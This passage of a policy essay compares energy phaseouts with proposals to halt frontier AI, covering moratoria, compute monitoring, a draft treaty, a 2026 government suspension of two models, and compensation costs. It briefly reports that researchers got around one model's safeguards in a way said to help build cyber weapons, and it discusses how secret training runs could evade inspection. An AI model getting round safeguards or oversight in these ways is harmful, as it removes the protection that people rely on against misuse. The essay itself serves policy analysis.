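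These differences are small for most factories but can be decisive for an aluminium smelter, which uses about 14 megawatt-hours of electricity to make a tonne of metal. The closures of the 2010s added $1.80 to the price of a megawatt-hour, which comes to $25 a tonne, about 1 percent of the selling price. For a smelter that buys at wholesale prices, the €21 gap with France in 2024 comes to almost €300 a tonne, more than a tenth of the selling price.

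In 2019 manufacturing still made up about a fifth of the German economy, roughly twice its share in France or Britain and well above its share in Italy. Output declined with the gas crisis, and in Germany's energy-intensive industries, such as chemicals, steel and paper, it has fallen by 15 to 20 percent since early 2022. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics found that energy-intensive output fell by about a third between early 2021 and late 2024, although the country still had reactors.

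Germany's bet that Russian gas would back up wind and solar power and make reactors unnecessary is at most part of the reason for its factory closures, although Heatmap News blames them on it. In 2023 the chemical company BASF announced that it would close an ammonia plant at Ludwigshafen. Ammonia plants use natural gas as a raw material, which a reactor can't replace. Germany's power plants burned less than a fifth of its gas, so even a full fleet of reactors would have left industry exposed.

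A high estimate of what a nuclear phaseout costs a country is the difference between its electricity price and France's, multiplied by all the electricity it uses. For Germany in 2024 that comes to about €10 billion, or 0.2 percent of economic output. For Italy, which paid €50 more per megawatt-hour than France, it is about €15 billion, or 0.7 percent. Both figures overstate the loss, because part of the higher price goes to domestic owners of wind farms and dams, and because France paid heavily to build its reactors. Italy's figure also includes the savings from a whole nuclear programme that it might never have completed.

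### Why countries can bear it

A country whose output is 0.25 percent lower each year than it would have been is still only about 0.25 percent poorer after thirty years. An economy that grows by 1.5 percent a year makes up that difference in two months. The loss would be much larger if the technology raised the growth rate itself. An extra percentage point of growth a year for thirty years would leave a rival about 35 percent richer.

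Trade also reduces an economic loss. When French electricity is cheaper, Germany can import it, or import aluminium made with it and produce something else. France's gain doesn't come at Germany's expense, and a German government that regrets the phaseout can build or buy power plants later, though at a price.

Military losses differ from economic ones because they depend on strength relative to an opponent. A country slightly poorer than its neighbour can still be comfortable, but one that is decisively weaker may lose territory or its independence, and it can't buy the missing weapons from its opponent. A country may also suffer no harm for a long time and then suffer it all at once. The Tokugawa shoguns could restrict firearms with little harm while no foreign power threatened Japan, but American warships forced the country to open its ports in 1854.

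Nuclear power offers a hint of the difference. No state with nuclear weapons has closed its last power reactor, and none of the five countries in the table has such weapons. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and a weapons programme doesn't need commercial power plants, as Israel's case shows. But the pattern fits Johnstone and Stirling's suspicion that military needs helped keep Britain's nuclear industry alive.

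### Which version survives

Energy phaseouts refute the claim that no country gives up productive technology. Germany closed profitable reactors while its neighbours kept theirs, and accepted a modest loss. Austria and Italy have gone without nuclear plants of their own for decades and remain rich. The claim has no exception for small losses, so it fails even if, as a defender could argue, the losses were small.

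The claim still holds worldwide for nuclear and coal power, because some countries continue to use them. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026) projects that only about 20,000 of today's 423,000 megawatts of reactor capacity will close before 2050, although it assumes that most reactors can run for up to 80 years. Three of the five countries that stopped using nuclear power are also seeking to return to it. Kazakhstan plans two large reactors and Italy has its enabling law. In Taiwan, a 2025 proposal to restart a reactor won too few votes to be valid. Voters approved a referendum in favour of nuclear power in November 2026, but a restart still needs safety approvals.

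CFCs are the exception to the claim that the world as a whole never gives up a productive technology. But most countries gained from the ban, and the treaty made it costly to stay out. None of these cases shows the whole world giving up a technology that still made its users better off on balance. Germany's example is therefore much more useful to a country wondering whether it can afford to stop alone than to anyone who needs every country to stop.

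## Does the evidence carry over to frontier AI?

A government that wanted to hold back frontier AI could order a phaseout, making companies switch off models that people already use, much as Germany closed its reactors. Or it could impose a moratorium, which would let people keep those models but forbid companies to build more capable ones. Energy policy offers precedents for both, but a moratorium on AI would be much easier to carry out than a phaseout.

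### Switching off and not building

The technical reason is that making a frontier model takes far more equipment than using one. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while a cluster of a few can run the finished model. (Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and is not the Matthew Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) A government can enforce a ban on training by monitoring large data centres, but to enforce a ban on use it would have to monitor small clusters as well. It also couldn't verify that a company had deleted a model, because the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips.

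Reactor closures have lasted much better than promises to close reactors, because anyone can see that a reactor has closed and dismantling it makes the closure expensive to reverse. A company that switched off an AI model could switch it on again the same day, so the evidence that closures last doesn't carry over to AI models already in use. It carries over better to models that nobody has trained, since training one would require a large data centre that inspectors could find.

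Most energy moratoria are weak precedents for frontier AI because they banned things that hardly anyone wanted to build, such as new reactors in Germany and Switzerland or new coal plants in Britain. AI companies badly want to build their next models. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, much of it in data centres, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

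### The American reactor halt

The halt in new American reactors is the closest match to an AI moratorium. After builders started work on the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina in 1978, nobody began another reactor in the United States until 2013. That reactor, at Vogtle in Georgia, opened in 2023. In 1973 the federal Atomic Energy Commission expected reactors to supply 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20 percent since the late 1980s.

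Utilities went on running the nuclear reactors they had, as people would keep existing AI systems under a moratorium. They also finished some reactors that they had already begun, and the rest of the economy kept growing. Heninger uses the case in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* to answer people who think that stopping AI would end in disaster or require a worldwide police state. Nuclear power stalled because safety rules grew stricter until new reactors were no longer profitable, although someone in 1978 who learned that the power source of the future was about to stall for 45 years might have expected a war or an economic collapse.

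The halt also slowed the technology abroad. Heninger points out that countries building reactors today still use designs from before 1970. Even China's experimental molten-salt reactor copies one that ran at Oak Ridge in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969. Similarly, an AI moratorium could achieve its aim of stopping more capable systems from appearing even while the use of existing ones spread. A halt in the leading country might also slow progress elsewhere.

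The precedent has two serious weaknesses. The first is that American utilities stopped ordering reactors because costs had soared, electricity demand grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and they could build coal and gas plants instead. No law required them to stop. The halt therefore shows that strict safety rules can stall an industry, but not that a government will forbid something companies are eager to build. The second weakness is that France, Japan, South Korea and later China kept building reactors. The United States could accept this because a French reactor poses little danger to Americans, which may not be true of a French AI system.

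### What could replace AI

Barnett and colleagues argue that AI has no substitute because a machine can in principle do any task, which is a strong argument against a phaseout. People did all of AI's present work a few years ago and could do most of it again, but more slowly and at greater cost. Customers pay a great deal for the difference. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, puts third-quarter revenue at $17 billion for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and $10 billion for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both companies' revenues were growing by about 50 percent a quarter, a rate that multiplies revenue about fivefold in a year.

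A moratorium would give up much less than an energy phaseout, because doctors, programmers and students would keep the tools they have, and companies could go on finding new uses for them. The loss would be whatever the next models can do that present ones can't. Barnett and colleagues would answer that this loss is what matters, because they expect systems that replace workers entirely to be far more competitive than systems that only assist them. A moratorium would probably forbid the systems that replace workers, and if those are one or two generations away, today's models are a poor substitute for them.

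Drago proposes building a better substitute on purpose, as governments did with renewable energy. Wind and solar power could not compete with coal at first, but subsidies supported them until mass production made them cheap. For AI, Drago's substitutes include systems that are superhuman in only one field, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and assistants that work for a single person and draw on what that person knows. Drago expects such tools to improve quickly because they would have many more customers than systems built to replace employees.

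The comparison with renewables is fair, but German renewables took more than twenty years to reach a quarter of the electricity supply. Drago concedes that there may be much less time with AI, because people who have lost their jobs can't pay for tools that would help them compete. Part of the case also rested on how clumsy AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, were in 2025, and they have become far more capable since. Specialised scientific systems are the most promising of these substitutes, because they could deliver much of the medical progress that Barnett and colleagues promise, without replacing workers in general.

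Some of Drago's other proposals would make a moratorium harder. Drago wants to spread AI among many small owners through open-source models, local computing and training methods that link distant machines. Peter Barnett lists these training methods and the spread of chips among the developments that could make restraint impossible, because governments would no longer have a few large sites to watch.

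### Falling behind

Germany's nuclear phaseout cost it 0.1 to 0.25 percent of its economic output a year. Barnett and colleagues expect a country that rejects AI to fall far behind the rest of the world, and if they are right about growth, the German example is of little use. Suppose a country without advanced AI grows by 2 percent a year. After ten years, a rival growing by 5 percent a year would be a third richer than if it had also grown by 2 percent, and a rival growing by 10 percent would be more than twice as rich. No energy phaseout has tested whether voters would accept a gap that large.

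Those growth rates are still forecasts. Heninger notes that politicians only know that someone is promising them enormous gains, and that backers of other technologies have made similar promises. This argument was stronger when Heninger made it in 2023 than it is now that AI companies earn tens of billions of dollars a quarter. But revenue is not national growth, and $27 billion a quarter is less than half a percent of American output.

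Another reply is that the leader's advantage may not last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a legal article, disputes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that whoever develops human-level AI first gains a strong lead because the system can improve itself. Heninger observes that copying a technology is much easier than inventing it. A country that waited could catch up later, much as a country without reactors can buy them. But this reply only addresses economic losses. Pejic reports that Anthropic's share price rose in early December partly on news that its models might have broken some quantum-encryption standards. If a rival can read a government's messages, that government may not get the chance to catch up.

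Peter Barnett, who wants governments to be able to stop AI, agrees with Mechanize that a country which slows down alone risks falling behind. Mechanize sees this as a reason not to try slowing down, while Peter Barnett concludes that restraint has to be international, with each side able to check the other. They disagree about whether rival states can make such an agreement. Critics of the Mechanize essay object that it treats humanity's ability to act together as fixed, though people can build institutions and tools that improve it. That is true over a century, but the companies hope to build the AI systems in question within years.

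The early nuclear age is the usual precedent for such an agreement. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control through the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union refused. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the literature, scholars conclude from this that a new technology can briefly make radical proposals politically possible, and that rivals won't regard a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. A moratorium that froze AI at its present level would lock in the lead American companies now have. China would presumably want something in return, such as access to the best existing models.

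### Harm that voters can see

The Fukushima accident achieved what decades of protest had not, because it gave voters an event to picture. In a summary of the AI Impacts case studies, Korzekwa finds that opponents of a technology cite such events for decades. Opponents of vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers still bring up the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. Korzekwa can't tell how much these events cause the opposition and how much they just illustrate it, but expects public attitudes to constrain AI as they constrained reactors. Regulators also have an incentive to refuse new technology, because the public blames them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for refusing something useful.

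AI has had no accident comparable to Fukushima. Its worst possible harms are still predictions, and the first clear demonstration of them may come too late to act on. Peter Barnett argues that governments should prepare early because nobody knows how to recognise the last moment at which they could still stop AI development. The CFC treaty shows that governments can act without a disaster, since they agreed to it before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole. But they expected to replace CFCs at modest cost.

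Voters would notice unemployment even without a disaster. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* compares today's complaints with those of the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. There were never more than a few thousand active Luddites, in an industry that employed as many as a million people. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital offence, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the Midlands and the north. The Luddites lost because far more people gained from cheap cloth than lost by it. Transformer expects the AI backlash to fail for the same reason, since most people would welcome lower legal fees even if young lawyers suffer.

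The same article gives reasons for doubt. AI threatens the jobs of lawyers, doctors, accountants and writers, who have much more influence on politics and the press than weavers did. It also argues that a technology meets more resistance the more labour it saves. The parallel with the Luddites is weakest if Barnett and colleagues are right, because a technology that took over nearly all jobs would leave few workers better off, at least until governments shared out the gains. A stronger case that AI has overwhelming advantages would therefore give more voters reason to oppose it.

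Public aversion to other technologies worked best when it came early. Korzekwa notes that climate scientists kept geoengineering off the agenda while the field was tiny. Many researchers have already invested their careers in AI, so a taboo among scientists is much less likely.

### Data centres, chips and copies

The phaseout of CFCs was easier to check because a few companies made nearly all of them. Frontier AI is similar for now. Peter Barnett reports that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres and that a few factories make virtually all the advanced chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, depends on this concentration. Korzekwa said in 2023 that the lessons of nuclear power would transfer better if powerful AI turned out to need large facilities and easily tracked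 equipment, as it has so far.

An unfinished reactor looks like a reactor, and scientists discovered the illegal CFC-11 from air samples without visiting a factory. But Korzekwa points out that a data centre training an AI may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine. Satellites and electricity records can reveal a large data centre, but inspectors would need access to the machines, or monitoring devices built into them, to know what it was computing.

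The bigger problem is that the computing power needed to train an AI model of a given ability falls every year, by estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 after five years at the slower rate, or about 30 after two years at the faster one. Reactors and chemical plants never shrank like that. An agreement that works by monitoring big data centres would need ever tighter limits and would eventually stop working.

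A moratorium would slow this decline, though nobody knows by how much. Heninger expects money and talent to move to other industries once companies can't profit from larger models. Drago stresses how few people can advance the frontier, and cites reports that Meta had to offer one researcher about $1.5 billion. A group that small is easier to track than most professions. Peter Barnett thinks restraint lasting more than a few months would need limits on some research as well as on chips. He warns that limits on human researchers would do little once AI systems can do the research themselves. The condition of few, easily seen sites therefore holds in 2026, but it may not hold for long.

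### The price of a buy-out

Governments have promised about $209 billion to companies, workers and regions that lose by coal phaseouts, Nacke and colleagues found. The sum covers 24 countries and payments over many years. The leading AI companies deal in much larger amounts:

| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Public compensation for coal phaseouts, 24 countries | 209 |
| Investment by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, third quarter of 2026 | more than 210 |
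| Investment by the same four companies, all of 2026 | 720–740 |
| Anthropic's commitments to pay for infrastructure | about 900 |
| OpenAI's latest target valuation | 1,250 |
| Anthropic's value at its November share sale | 1,500 |

Four companies invested as much in three months as governments have promised to everyone who loses out from the end of coal, although some of the companies' spending has nothing to do with AI. The investment figures come from Fitzgerald, the valuations from Pejic, and the infrastructure commitments from Singh (2026), *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*

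Buying Anthropic and OpenAI at these prices would cost $2.75 trillion, 13 times the coal compensation. The true price would be higher, since Anthropic's shares had risen by about a third by 1 December and the sum leaves out Google and every other developer. The $2.75 trillion is roughly 9 percent of a year's American output. If the government borrowed it at 4 percent and repaid it over 30 years, it would pay about $160 billion a year, or 0.5 percent of present output. No country spends more than 0.1 percent of its output a year on coal compensation, but Germany's renewable subsidies came to about 0.8 percent of its output in 2017. A rich country could afford the buy-out, but it would be compensating those who lose out far more generously than any phaseout has.

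A moratorium should cost much less than a buy-out because the companies could keep selling their present models. Investors valued Anthropic at 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion, and most of that value depends on expected growth. If a company limited to its present models were worth five times its revenue, Anthropic would be worth $340 billion and its owners would lose almost $1.2 trillion.

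A government might not have to pay even that. Germany's Constitutional Court gave reactor owners nothing for the extra running time they had been granted in 2010. It made the state pay only for older allowances that the fixed closing dates had made unusable and for investments the state had encouraged. Dutch judges rejected claims over a coal ban that the owners should have foreseen. AI companies would struggle to claim they had no warning, since, as Transformer notes, they issue some of the direst warnings themselves. American courts follow their own rules, so these rulings are only an indication of how they might decide. The infrastructure commitments could be harder to deal with, because suppliers are relying on them to build data centres and power plants, although some of these could still be used to run existing models.

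The politics of compensation are also different. Coal workers fought to keep their plants open, and governments sent most of the money to their regions. Many workers would gain from an AI moratorium, at least in the short run, because it would protect their jobs, so governments would not need to compensate one of the main groups they paid in coal phaseouts. But investors' losses would now reach beyond a few rich backers. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and Pejic reports that it has since joined a widely followed index of large companies. Ordinary savers and pension funds now own part of it through funds that track the index, and they would notice if its share price fell. AI companies can also spend far more on lobbying than a lignite producer. Peter Barnett expects them to lobby against restraint and warns that they may use their own AI systems to influence the public.

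### Where the harm falls

The United States stood to gain from giving up CFCs even if no other country did. The harm from a nuclear accident is mostly local, so Germany reduced the danger to Germans by closing its reactors, even though France kept its own.

Korzekwa observes that most technologies become more dangerous as more of them are used, so two nuclear plants are about twice as dangerous as one, but a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, Korzekwa concludes, restraint as successful as it was with nuclear power would still not be enough.

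Suppose five countries are building advanced AI and each has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. If one country stops, the chance falls to 34 percent, a real improvement for that country. Now suppose each has a 90 percent chance. The chance of catastrophe is then 99.999 percent with five countries and 99.99 percent with four, so stopping alone achieves practically nothing. At the higher risk, a country gains much less by stopping alone, but all five gain much more by stopping together.

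Some of the concessions that made the Montreal Protocol work are therefore not available for AI. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, which did little harm because they used few CFCs. A similar delay for some countries would defeat an AI agreement if one system anywhere could be catastrophic. The protocol also survived the hidden CFC-11 breach, which probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly, but an AI agreement might not survive a hidden breach.

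In one respect AI is a better candidate for a treaty than most weapons are. A state that builds a bomb expects it to hurt someone else, but a state that lost control of an AI system would be among the victims. If the main governments believed that, each would have its own reason to stop, as the United States did with CFCs. So far they have not agreed on how large the danger is. Barnett and colleagues think the benefits of full automation will probably far exceed the costs. If they are right, a moratorium would be a sacrifice, and there is no case of the whole world giving up a technology that left most countries better off.

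### How long a moratorium would have to last

The inevitability claim allows for delay, so the length of a pause matters to both sides. Most of the historical pauses Heninger has found lasted about 50 years. Heninger reports that Matthew Barnett himself has argued that increasingly strict regulation by existing institutions might hold up AI research for 50 years, but that a thousand-year pause would take something more drastic. Heninger replies that no institution lasts a thousand years unless each generation persuades the next to keep it, and that a police state is no better at this than an ordinary regulator.

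If both of them are right about 50 years, much of the practical disagreement disappears, because a government deciding about AI now doesn't need to know whether humanity will eventually build it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) treats the choice as a trade-off between learning by developing a technology, which is risky when people can't undo the result, and learning by waiting, which postpones the benefits. Holding back now preserves the option of stopping later if what people learn in the meantime is unfavorable. But the same paper finds that the public call in 2023 for a pause in giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. Waiting is worth most when researchers use the time to learn something they couldn't have learned by building.

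Maas, who collected cases of restraint for Verfassungsblog, is cautious about AI for a different reason. States have found it easier to drop projects that were far from completion, had an uncertain payoff, produced nothing to sell in the meantime, and were controlled by a single institution. Frontier AI has several competing developers, and each new model earns money at once. Maas still thinks the record of restraint is better than people at the time expected, and suggests steering investment in hardware as well as negotiating treaties, because the hardware an industry has already bought influences which kind of research it pursues.

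AI differs from energy in several ways that would not change the conclusion that a moratorium is possible. While training still takes a large data centre and chips from a few factories, it matters little that people can do AI research from anywhere and send a finished model across a border in minutes. AI companies are large enough to be formidable opponents, but a rich country could afford to compensate them. AI has had no accident like Fukushima, which makes a moratorium less likely at any given moment, but an accident could change that within weeks, as Fukushima did in Germany.

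Other differences would change this conclusion. If advanced AI raises growth by several percentage points or gives its owner a decisive military advantage, no country will stop alone for long, and the German example becomes irrelevant. If a single system can endanger everyone, national moratoria are of little use, and a worldwide one needs almost perfect compliance. If a dangerous model can be trained on a few hundred chips, or somebody publishes one, governments can no longer rely on training being easier to stop than use. The first two conditions are still open questions, but the third will eventually be met unless governments slow the research behind it.

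## Phaseout tools in proposals to restrain AI

In 2025 and 2026, people who wanted to restrain frontier AI turned to local votes, a government order, a lawsuit and a draft treaty. All four have counterparts in the history of nuclear power and CFCs. None appears to have stopped a company from training a frontier model.

### Votes against data centres

In the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026, communities in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, but its 40 losses differed in effect. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, so 20 of the 41 votes stopped some kind of building. Nine others had no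 legal force.

Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that residents worried about water, electricity, noise and land. An October poll in Ohio, which held 21 of the votes, found 71 percent of people in favour of a temporary ban on new data centres.

The campaign against German reactors also began at single sites such as Wyhl, but refusing a site restricted reactor developers more than it restricts data centre developers. A few state governments controlled the reactor licences, and a reactor has to be within reach of the grid it supplies. A data centre can train a model for customers anywhere, so a developer refused a site in Ohio can build in another state or abroad. The refusal delays the company and raises its costs, but does not affect data centres already running.

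Some of the bans would still allow a large training run. Four Ohio towns voted to ban data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its server and cooling, so a site just under the limit could hold about 18,000 of them. Peter Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Protests at German nuclear sites ended nuclear power only after the movement had formed its own party and won over a larger one. In the United States, a major party would have to take up opposition to data centres. There are signs of this in Ohio, where the Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after making data centres a central theme of his campaign. But quieter data centres with their own power supply would satisfy many of these voters without slowing AI.

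### Nineteen days without two models

The American government has already forced a company to withdraw frontier models, using a single letter. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while only selected cybersecurity partners could use Mythos. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

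Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said this could help people make a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. It also reports Anthropic's reply that the method exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

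The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note, calls their use for AI models unprecedented.

The legal basis is uncertain. Tech Policy Press points out that export law assumes something crosses a border, but a user in Paris who queries a model in Virginia receives only an answer. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog adds that the letter targeted the models themselves rather than any particular dangerous output. The tool is also a poor fit for a general halt, because a company that could check its users' nationality could keep selling to Americans. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight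 Models* (Khawam, 2026) stresses another limit: once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, it can't take them back.

The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June. Both models were back on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had trained a filter that blocks the Amazon method in over 99 percent of cases and had promised officials earlier access to future models. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a return to the status quo.

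Merkel's order to stop Germany's oldest reactors came three days after the Fukushima earthquake and held because parliament turned it into law within four months. The order against Anthropic took effect in hours and lapsed after 19 days, and no law followed. Rozenshtein argues that both sides wanted a quick end because a long ban would have driven away Anthropic's customers and could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. The consultancy Stratfor, in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), warned that such limits could hand Chinese rivals a victory. Competitiveness became a concern in the Anthropic case in less than three weeks, while German voters hardly noticed the competitive penalty of their phaseout in a decade.

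The order's longer-lasting effect was on how companies release models. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July officials cleared a general launch. In early August the administration reportedly finished a framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now need permission in practice, although the president's executive order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) says it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered.

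Stricter licensing did much to stall American reactors, without any law against building them. Comparable restrictions on AI have been mild so far. The two delays lasted 19 and 12 days, and they affected the release of finished models rather than the training of new ones. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the government restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure and court review. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block dangerous models. A statute would make the next order more likely to last.

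### A lawsuit against five developers

On 12 November 2026 four non-profit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Their evidence includes cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that AI could destroy humanity. They also dispute the inevitability claim, writing that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

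The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the allegedly unlawful practices include building AI that improves itself and developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

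The energy and CFC cases suggest that the plaintiffs will struggle to get a ban. German courts mostly rejected the arguments against reactors. The 1984 suit over CFCs produced a timetable for regulation, but American law already required the Environmental Protection Agency to decide. No statute forbids training a frontier model, so the judge in San Francisco would have to find a ban in general rules about business conduct. Private plaintiffs suing under those rules must also show that they themselves lost money or property.

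Even if the suit succeeded completely, it would bind only five developers, and Chinese companies could continue. It may do more as a source of pressure. DuPont came to support limits on CFCs while a court timetable and bills in Congress made regulation look likely, and Democrats who want to regulate AI have just won control of Congress.

### A draft treaty beside the Montreal Protocol

In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. That November, Peter Barnett and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would be a moratorium, because people could keep using existing models. It would limit the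 number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| | Montreal Protocol | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Each country's yearly production and consumption of CFCs | The size of each training run: banned above 10²⁴ operations, and subject to approval above 10²² |
| Changing the limits | Two-thirds of members, with majorities of both rich and poor countries | The director-general can act at once for 30 days; after that the United States and China must both agree |
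| Checking | Governments report their own figures | Governments register every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips within 120 days, and inspectors work on site |
| Trade with non-members | No trade in CFCs or products containing them, unless the country keeps to the limits | Members normally refuse to sell AI chips and the machines that make them |
| Exceptions | Essential uses, which members approve each year | Activities judged safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars |
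| Research | Expert panels assess substitutes | Members ban research that would make powerful AI cheaper or easier to build |

The Montreal Protocol limits total CFCs because ozone loss depends on how much the world releases. The MIRI draft instead limits the compute used in any single training run, because one sufficiently capable model could cause a catastrophe. Its main threshold is slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. Between 50 and 100 models had passed that threshold by mid-2025.

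The ban on research has no counterpart in the Montreal Protocol, but the other limits would fail without it. Anyone could keep 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. At half their top speed, these chips would perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years, so the main limit would be hard to break in secret. But if research keeps cutting the computation needed for a given ability even threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today will take about 1.2 × 10²² (10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴) in four years, which the same chips could perform in nine days.

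Restricting research would raise difficult legal questions in the United States. The nearest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as someone produces it, even outside government. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech.

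The trade rule could be stronger than Montreal's. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. In Barrett's joining game, most countries outside the treaty would lose a great deal without access to both. China would lose less because it has begun to make its own AI chips. It joined the Montreal Protocol only once there was a fund for poorer countries, and the MIRI draft instead offers it an equal share of control with the United States.

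### Checking compliance

A secret training run leaves much less evidence than the illegal CFC-11 production did. The MIRI researchers think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100, including their own threshold of 16, to be quite difficult. Governments could use sales records and whistleblowers to find small clusters, but these methods work poorly if the government itself is hiding them.

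Chips that reliably report what they are computing are probably two to five years away, so until then governments would have to admit foreign inspectors permanently or switch the machines off. Armed forces and intelligence agencies would resist. The draft allows lighter checks at sensitive sites but acknowledges that other countries might see this as unfair.

The draft's weakest point today is its treatment of existing models. It leaves people largely free to run them, because in August 2025 such models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Models have since become far more capable. If they can now do much of the research themselves, a treaty would also have to control how people use them, which the MIRI researchers say would require more invasive inspections.

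### The United States and China

The MIRI researchers acknowledge that there is no political will for their treaty, and that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up.

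The United States would have to give up its lead, which the MIRI researchers accept. President Trump wants rapid development to stay ahead of China, though Swenson reports that he has shown some openness to further safeguards. The order against Anthropic is evidence for both sides of this dispute. An administration committed to winning the race withdrew the country's most capable public model over a security worry, but it kept the restriction in place for less than a month.

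The MIRI researchers suggest approaching the treaty in stages, starting with measures that let governments see what others are doing. The Montreal Protocol also began with less than a ban, but its initial goal of halving CFC use would by itself have prevented a great deal of harm. Sharing information about AI would not by itself slow AI development, so its value depends on governments taking the next step.

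### Compensation and other missing tools

Compensation plays only a small part in these proposals, although every large country with an ambitious coal phaseout has used it. The notes to the MIRI draft mention the clause of the US Constitution that requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Owners would keep most large data centres under the draft, so a government might argue that it had not taken anything, as Germany's Constitutional Court held about reactors. American judges might disagree if a ban had destroyed most of a company's value.

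Paying researchers would be much cheaper than paying shareholders. The MIRI notes cite the International Science and Technology Center, which the United States and other countries set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. The notes estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Paying each of them $1 million a year for ten years would cost $50 billion, about a quarter of what governments have promised for coal. That salary would be too little for the few researchers who earn far more, but it could keep most of the others from joining a secret project.

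The proposals also omit long notice, for good reason. The Dutch law gave coal plant owners ten years, which helped the state avoid paying them compensation. An AI company with ten years' notice of a ban on training would try to train the most powerful models it could before the deadline. Transferable allowances like those in Germany's 2002 law would have a similar defect because an AI company could buy its rivals' allowances and use them all on one enormous training run.
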